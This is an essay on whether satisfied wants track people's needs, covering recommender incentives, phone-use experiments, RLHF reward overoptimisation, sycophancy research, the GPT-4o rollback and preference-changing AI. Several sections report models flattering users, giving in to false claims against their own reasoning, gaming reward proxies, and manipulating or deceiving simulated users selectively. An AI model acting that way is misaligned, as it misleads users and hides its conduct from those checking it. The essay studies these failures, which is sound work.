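Users could try to teach an algorithm what they want by ignoring everything else. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much of a burden this is for them. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm has information about how users behave and uses it to maximise the time they spend.

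Shirali gives the example of a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer's songs keep her listening for 30 minutes and calm music keeps her listening for 10. If she accepts the songs every time, the algorithm does best by offering only those. Calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm only when she accepts the songs less than a third of the time.

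Each refusal costs her the pleasure of the song. Let R be her reward from calm music and r her smaller reward from the singer. If enough users share her taste, the algorithm will respond even when she refuses only some of the songs. If most users simply want the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead further than about

R / (R − r)

recommendations. With R = 10 and r = 2, almost any foresight is enough. With r = 9, she has to look 10 recommendations ahead. If she is less patient, her best strategy is to accept every song, and she ends up serving the algorithm's aim instead of her own. The required foresight is greatest when the two kinds of music are almost equally good for her, so an impatient user may lose little each time, although the losses add up.

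A button that takes some effort to press, such as one marked "not interested", reduces how far ahead she needs to look, because she can show what she wants while refusing fewer songs. If pressing it lowers her payoff by 1 and r is 9, she needs to look only 8 recommendations ahead instead of 10. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm has worked out their strategies, but real users often don't know whether their clicks make any difference.

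### Paying to use a phone less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people use their phones more than they would choose in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. An app on each person's phone recorded the time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers assigned two treatments at random. Some participants could set daily time limits for each app. These limits took effect the next day, and participants usually couldn't override them immediately. Some earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

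The limits were optional, but 78% of the people who could set them chose limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to have the limits for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they expected to follow their own plans without them.

The payments cut app use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, the same people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the next three, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

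Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits alone account for 22 of those minutes. The rest comes from habit, since extra use today makes people want more tomorrow. The size of this habit effect depends on the model's assumptions.

People vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% wanted no change in their phone use, and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

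Participants also underestimated their future use by about 4%, even right after the researchers reminded them of their recent use. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model never makes this error and so always quits before visits become harmful on average, but real users might stay longer.

Using the apps less made people feel only slightly better. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or $20 billion a year for all American users. People can still value a product that they overuse, and the researchers compare this loss with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its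 American users.

The participants volunteered during the first months of the pandemic, before short videos became so popular. The surveys also guided them to set limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect without this guidance. But when they weighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

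### What Twitter's ranking selected

The phone experiment measured how long people used an app but not which posts they would rather have seen. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied which posts people wanted to see on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected tweets through each user's browser. They gathered the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had ranked highest for that user and the newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

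Among the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones. They did slightly prefer the algorithm's selection across all subjects. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people wanted on politics, although it was useful on most subjects.

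Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, which some platforms partly do using surveys. The new feed contained less anger and hostility, but it risked showing people fewer tweets from the other political side. Users who ask for a calmer feed may not have considered that risk.

### Whether a true preference exists

Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, rejects the idea that people have true preferences that their mistakes conceal. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argue that behavioural economists picture a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, removing the errors would reveal the rational person's preferences.

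Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake or fruit, whichever he sees first. An economist might blame poor attention or weak will. But even with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, he might still feel more like cake when it is in front of him. Nothing in logic or psychology guarantees that he has a preference that stays the same wherever the cake is.

Sugden therefore proposes, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), to judge markets by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they may want, without asking whether they would endorse it later. On this view, the man who meant to read but watched videos may have changed his mind, and his regret the next morning is another passing opinion.

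Bernheim accepts much of this. He suspects that people form an overall ranking of their options only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that they weigh their feelings differently each time. But he still thinks economists can discard a choice that rests on a false belief, since the belief is false whether or not a true preference lies behind the choice.

Sugden's objection is more damaging to claims about self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, and the 31% estimate depends on treating what people would have chosen in advance as the correct amount of phone use. Someone who agrees with Sugden could still welcome the time limits, because they gave people an option that many wanted and would pay for. But they would not call the phone use the limits prevented a mistake.

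Reflective answers can also be biased. People asked how much time they should spend on their phones may give the answer that sounds respectable, or forget what it is like to be tired. A nurse who plans on Sunday to read long articles after work may need rest on Tuesday night, and silly videos may provide it. Bernheim and Rangel note that people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate.

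The phone experiment is less open to this criticism than a survey, because participants gave up money for the limits and most kept using them for weeks. The Twitter audit relies entirely on what people said, and users who enjoyed an angry tweet may not have wanted to admit it, perhaps even to themselves.

### A collective trap

People can also regret a product's existence without any conflict between two selves. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American university students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much students would pay, or would need to be paid, for the students at their university, themselves included, to deactivate their accounts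 together. Students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might act on their answers.

On average, users wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other users stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

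The two answers are consistent because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. If four weeks in which nobody at the university uses TikTok are worth $0 to a user, then four weeks of using it along with everyone else are worth −$28. The user would want $59 to stop while the others continued, so being the only one without it must be worth about −$87.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
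|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including you | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except you | −$87 | −$57 |

Students without accounts reported the same kind of loss. They would have paid $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram.

A student who joins TikTok because her friends are on it is choosing the better of her two options, given what they do, and she would make the same choice after any amount of reflection. A time limit on her own phone would only cut her off from them. A person with weak will, by contrast, would gain from such a limit even if nobody else had one. The same user may have both problems, but she can solve only the problem of weak will on her own.

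Sugden's objection does not apply here either. The students had one set of preferences, so the researchers did not have to decide which of two selves to believe. The students could act on only some of those preferences, because no individual can choose for everyone to leave, but they did not disown the choices they made.

This matters for estimates of what free digital products are worth. These products have no price, so economists often ask people how much compensation they would need to give one up. Schreyer (2026), in *What's in A Price?*, shows that their answers measure the income that would make up for losing the product with everything else unchanged, which includes what other people use. Schreyer notes that the framework doesn't capture benefits or harms to others.

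For 1,000 TikTok users like those in the study, the usual method gives a value of $59,000, or $59 each, for four weeks of use. The same users would together pay $28,000 for everyone to leave. The $59 includes the loss from being left out, which would not exist if nobody used TikTok. Estimates of this kind, including some that put a platform's value in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, can show that individuals would miss the platform, but not that its users are better off than if it did not exist.

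The size of the trap outside universities is unknown. Students at one university know many of the same people, so they may lose more than most users by being left out. The students also answered questions about a four-week absence. A longer one would give friends time to find other ways to keep in touch, though they might move to another app and fall into the same trap there.

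## Training chat assistants on approval

Companies that build chat assistants also learn from what people choose. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the assistant to write more answers like the ones they pick. Comparing two answers takes more thought than letting the next video play, but people can still pick an answer that does not help them, and training then produces more answers like it.

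### From ratings to a score

A language model starts by learning to continue text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then on human ratings, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

To train on ratings, developers have to turn choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use to analyse this kind of training. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

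probability that a person picks A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher is chosen about 88% of the time. Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers train a reward model, usually another language model, to estimate them. They adjust it until the formula's probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

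In D = N + W, D is the reward model's score for an answer, N is how well the answer meets the user's need, and W is the gap between them. This gap has several sources. Suppose the bus driver asks whether he can skip his tablets because he feels well. A rater with no medical training can't check the two answers and may pick the more confident one. If the driver does the rating, he may pick the answer that agrees with him. Either way, the rating comes within minutes, but skipping the tablets might not lead to a stroke until years later.

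Ratings still contain a lot of information about what helps people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained this way with GPT-3, an earlier model that had learned only to continue text. People preferred a trained model's answers to GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The trained models also made things up about half as often in tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied. The second result is better evidence of usefulness because it does not depend on which answers people liked.

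### Pushing the score too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when developers push a reward model's score ever higher. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers to score highly on a smaller model and checked the results with the gold one.

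The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. In one method, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. Let d measure how far this selection moves the answers away from what the language model would otherwise have written. (It is the square root of a statistic called the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) The gold score then follows

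R = d(α − βd),

where the average answer before selection scores 0. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. With reinforcement learning the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the chosen answer is no better than a random one.

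With independent normal distributions, as in the home-help example, the gold score would not have fallen, so either the errors had some other distribution or another of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants caused the fall. Larger reward models and more labels improved gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving too far from the original answers had the same effect as stopping early.

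These curves show how a copy of a judge departs from the original, assuming the original is correct. If human raters like flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will score it highly, and flattery will register as quality on the curve. More optimisation could therefore stop meeting people's needs before the curve peaks.

### What raters reward

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user in ways that make its answers less accurate or helpful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user said they had written it. When a user questioned correct answers without giving a reason, Claude 1.3, one of the five, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

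To find out whether ratings were to blame, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose. But truthful answers also had an advantage, and no single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on an answer's chance of being chosen.

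Optimising for the reward model behind Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the assistant less likely to adopt users' wrong beliefs or repeat their mistakes, though the same reward model did better when prompted to favour truthful answers. During reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so human ratings can't be the only source.

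Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, to choose between a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception and a truthful one that explained the error. The workers usually chose the truthful answer, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors came from being unable to check the answers rather than from defending their own beliefs.

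Later work suggests that the taste for agreement is weaker than this research made it seem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate agreement with a user who is right from agreement that misleads. In three collections of human comparisons, including the one from Anthropic, the more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

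Preferences for unwarranted agreement differed across the three collections. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project that recruits people in five countries to study differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Ratings may therefore depend as much on who the raters are and what they think their task is as on any general liking for flattery.

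Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these comparisons, so they can't say how much sycophancy such small differences would produce. But they showed that a small bias can grow in training when an AI system does the rating, as it now often does. They had a language model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers to users that "validate their views". The researchers then trained some copies of a small model under rules that favoured a value and others under rules that favoured its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group wrongly agreed with users 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased wrong agreement and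 others reduced it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Four days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the new answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself,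 but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

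The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, which measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A model that had learned to win approval even when that made it less helpful would have passed. OpenAI's accounts do not show how much of the change came from the thumbs data, since the update altered several things at once and the company described its assessment as early.

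Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied that kind of signal by itself in 2024, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive the users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that looked at average ratings, or tested the model with its own staff, could easily miss this. The users were simulated, though, so the study doesn't show how often real feedback would reward the same behaviour.

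### Flattering advice

The strongest evidence that people approve of advice that may harm them comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than the humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

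The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who were affirmed felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return for more advice.

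In two experiments based on imagined conflicts, neither the tone of the answer nor whether participants believed it came from a person or a machine clearly affected these judgements. Participants often called the flattering assistants "objective" or "fair". Someone who thinks an assistant is impartial has little reason to discount its praise or press the thumbs-down button.

The experiments compared flattering advice with advice from an assistant that disapproved, so they can't show whether flattering advice is worse than none. They also mainly measured what people intended to do. Participants may sometimes have been right about a quarrel that the researchers knew from only one side.

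Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, found that people enjoyed one kind of chatbot more but felt they learned more from another. According to a Korean-language account of the study, Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, but those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The third, a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings, had nearly the same effects as the validating one.

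Participants' reports of having learned something are also only ratings, and Lee does not mention testing what they knew afterwards. But the result shows that ratings depend heavily on the question, so a company that asked users whether they had enjoyed the chat would train a different assistant from one that asked what they had learned.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who had no assistant, and their results are more reassuring. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The assistant gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers,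 82% of whom had expected the assistant to push people further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the assistant made people slightly more accurate.

When the researchers told the assistant to be more sycophantic, most of the convergence disappeared, although people with opposite leanings still did not move further apart than those without an assistant. Participants also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This appears to contradict the other two studies, but those compared agreement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to an assistant that was already agreeable. People may like some validation but tire of too much. If so, a developer who maximised approval would stop at the amount of flattery users like best, which could still be more than is good for them. All three studies measured reactions to short conversations, and weeks of use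 might change what people want.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Assistants have not become noticeably less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including products on the market in September 2026 such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024.

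Longer conversations reveal more about how assistants respond to disagreement. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is wrong and never gives in. The simulated user asked a question that contained a false assumption or a stereotype, then challenged each of the assistant's replies with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often four models ended up asserting the false assumption or stereotype as true.

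| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | False assumption, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and a human who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 88% of them.

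Few of these failures come from a lack of knowledge. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, they found the correct position there in 50% to 89% of the failed replies they analysed. In one conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing with the user would be a lie, then agreed anyway. A model trained to win approval might well behave like this, but the test can't show that ratings caused it.

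Few real users argue this persistently. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study of seven models in which the user just repeated the same falsehood. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. These figures count single replies, while those in the table count whole conversations, so the two tests' results differ by less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues also found that models gave in more often to arguments adapted to their replies than to a script written in advance.

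### Pooling ratings

Ratings can mislead when a person approves of the wrong answer. They can also fail people who know exactly what they need, because developers usually pool everyone's choices to train one reward model.

Suppose nine in ten users slightly prefer answers set out in tables. The tenth uses a screen reader, which reads text aloud, and can hardly follow a table. Let a table be worth 0.5 more than plain text to each of the nine, and 8 less to the tenth. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each of the nine picks the table 62% of the time and the tenth almost never does. If all ten rate equally often, the table wins 56% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.24 above plain text. But the average benefit of the table is

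0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 8 = −0.35.

The reward model scores the table higher, even though the table does more harm than good. The tenth user can only vote against it every time, and those votes would count the same if the table were ten times as bad. Training makes the problem worse, because an assistant that maximises the score will use a table whenever it can, and a 56% majority then gets the format it prefers nearly every time.

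Unlike willingness to pay, pooled ratings do not favour the rich if raters come from every income group, but they lose most of the information about how much each person has at stake. They also leave out people who stop using the assistant because it serves them so badly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several studies that found this kind of training can give too little weight to minority groups. They examine how developers could use separate records of each person's preferences, either to choose the behaviour with the greatest total benefit or to limit the harm to any one group. But if strong preferences counted for more, people would have a reason to exaggerate. One way to remove this incentive is to take a separate vote on each kind of request, but that ignores how strongly anyone feels, so the screen-reader user would lose again.

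Another option is to give different people different answers. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and promised them more control. If the assistant has information that someone uses a screen reader, it can leave out tables for that person alone.

But an assistant that knows more about its users may also agree with them more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph about an invented user, then a message from that user that in many cases called for correction or doubt. The profile made every model more likely to agree when it should not have. The increase averaged about 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from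 the message, as it often would in ordinary use.

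## Wants shaped by those who supply them

People's wants depend partly on what they can get and on what others try to sell them. Villagers may stop wanting a clinic because they have never had one, and a customer may want a product because its maker spent a year persuading her. In either case, satisfied wants are weak evidence that people's needs are met.

### Wants that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory on the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In his account, an adaptive preference is a want that has adjusted, without the person noticing, to what they can have. He contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to want less, as a Stoic or a monk might. An observer who recorded only choices could not tell either kind of person from someone who had never wanted the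 thing in the first place.

Sen thought adaptation made satisfaction an especially bad guide to the lives of very poor people, who may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. He cited a health survey carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers reported that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows. Widows were generally the more deprived group, but a health service that relied on these answers would have given priority to widowers.

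Martha Nussbaum gives a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. Their village had no reliable source of clean water, but they had apparently not felt angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to press local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. In D = N + W, the gap W had been large and negative, and the programme brought it closer to zero. Outsiders who change what people want can therefore make demand a better measure of need.

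Critics object that calling people's preferences adaptive insults them, because it treats them as too damaged by their circumstances to know their own minds. The philosopher Uma Narayan made this point in 2002 about women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi, who live in seclusion and veil in public. Many found the veil uncomfortable and resented the limits on their movement and education, but they also valued the modesty and standing that came with it. In her view, they were bargaining with the options they had, and outsiders who called them dupes had missed this. Elizabeth Barnes has similarly complained that when disabled people report that their lives go well, others often dismiss the report as adaptation, though they would believe it from anyone else. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argued that many adaptive preferences are perfectly rational, and that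 whether one is rational should depend on the person's own considered view of it.

The objection is strong against anyone who infers a need from hardship and contentment alone. If a poor woman's complaints count as evidence of need and her contentment counts as evidence of adaptation, nothing she says could show that she is fine. The objection is much weaker where someone has measured the need separately. A doctor who finds that a widow is anaemic can conclude that she needs treatment without making any claim about her psychology or forcing the treatment on her. The evidence of her need is then the blood test, and adaptation explains why the survey missed it.

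### Galbraith and Hayek

Suppliers have more reason to enlarge wants than to shrink them. In *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the belief that a rich country should always try to produce more. In the chapter *The Dependence Effect*, he argued that production cannot be justified by the wants it satisfies if it also creates those wants. Production creates some wants passively, because people want what they see their neighbours enjoying, and producers create others actively through advertising.

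Suppose a household wants ten things and has eight of them. The economy grows and the household can afford a ninth, but advertising has meanwhile made it want an eleventh. It now has nine of the eleven things it wants, so it is still two short. Sales have risen, but sales alone don't show whether the household is better off. Galbraith concluded that economists could no longer assume that higher production means higher welfare.

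Galbraith also drew a stronger conclusion, that wants which advertisers can create are not very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that this does not follow. He thought people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn almost all their other wants from others, as nobody wanted literature before there was any. If a want had to arise spontaneously to be important, novels and music would be worthless, and so would the efforts of teachers who give pupils a taste for poetry.

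Hayek's examples show that the stronger conclusion is wrong, and so does the case of the bus driver, who needs his tablets but will want them only if somebody persuades him. We can't tell how much depends on satisfying a want from the fact that it had to be taught.

But Hayek's reply does not refute the weaker conclusion. He showed that some learned wants are valuable, but a rise in sales does not show which ones. In a satirical example, Galbraith imagined a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The humanitarian is right to want the pedestrians treated, since they need the beds as urgently as any other patients, but he should not count each treatment as a gain for the town, because the fair comparison is with a town in which the doctor drives carefully.

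Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants. He denied that any producer could, because each one competes with many others and consumers learn from one another as well as from advertisements. Some studies find that advertising raises total consumption, while others find that firms advertise more after consumption has risen. Hayek's argument is strongest for goods like cereal, which many firms advertise and many neighbours have tried, and weaker where a person depends on one adviser who also sells the remedy.

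### Doctors who advise and supply

A patient usually can't judge whether an operation is necessary, so the surgeon who would be paid for it often decides how much surgery the patient will ask for. Health economists call it supplier-induced demand when a doctor uses this influence to sell more care than the patient would want if he knew what the doctor knows. The term doesn't cover demand that doctors create in their patients' interest, such as when a doctor persuades a patient to take tablets he would want if he were as well informed as she is.

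In 1961 Milton Roemer observed that hospital beds tended to fill up however many there were. In 1978 Victor Fuchs estimated that 10% more surgeons per person led to about 3% more operations per person. If patients' needs alone decided who had surgery, the number of surgeons should have made little difference.

But inducement is only one possible explanation. Surgeons may settle where many people already want operations. More surgeons also mean shorter waits and journeys, so some of the extra demand will come from patients who already needed operations but had not had them. Statisticians try to remove these effects by using factors that attract doctors to an area but should not affect its residents' health. In 1994, David Dranove and Paul Wehner applied the usual method to childbirth and found that a larger supply of obstetricians seemed to cause more births. Obstetricians do not persuade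 people to have babies, so the method must have been detecting something other than inducement.

A better test compares patients who differ in how easily a doctor could mislead them. In *Physicians Treating Physicians* (2016), Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi compared mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who were not. The doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean, which usually earns American hospitals and obstetricians more than other births do. Their choice of hospital or obstetrician explained only about a quarter of the difference. The researchers also compared Californian hospitals with different financial incentives, which had a large effect on how often other mothers had caesareans but little effect on how often mothers who were doctors did.

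Doctors may differ from other mothers in ways the researchers could not observe, and obstetricians may take special care with colleagues. But neither easily explains the effect of the incentives. Mothers who were doctors also had better health outcomes, which suggests that some of the extra operations did harm. The estimate does not support the idea that doctors can create demand without limit, since most of the caesareans would have happened anyway.

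### When changing the user pays

An obstetrician may advise a patient a few times in her life, while an AI system may talk to the same person every day, and its developers can train it on her responses. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a system would do best by changing what its user wants.

In their model, a user has a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines the reward for each of the system's actions, and those actions can change the state. A standard model of this kind has one fixed reward function, whereas here an action's value can depend on which version of the user judges it.

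Their main example is a recommendation system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would hate this and would score it −100. But one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. Suppose that leaving the original Bob alone scores 0. If each step is scored by Bob as he is at that moment, showing him conspiracies for H steps earns

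−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracies, scored by Bob at each moment | Always show conspiracies, scored by Bob as he was at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 | −1,000 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert Bob because doing so maximises the satisfaction it was built to maximise. It need not be hostile or mistaken. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time pursue roughly this objective, since each click depends on what the user wants at that moment.

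The example depends on its numbers, but the reasoning is more general. Changing the user lowers the system's reward once and raises it at every later step, which gives the system an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. In another of their examples, a woman called Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she will be happier eating fast food without guilt than struggling with a diet.

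Scoring by the user's original preferences would protect Bob, but it fails in other cases. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the system would be rewarded for keeping him that way, even if he later began to doubt them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system scored by his first ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Scoring by the user's final preferences is worse, since the system can then score well by turning the user into someone who approves of whatever it did. Training an assistant on ratings that people give after reading its answers resembles this last method, which may be one reason assistants flatter. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence in some case or is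 so restrictive that it often rules out doing anything.

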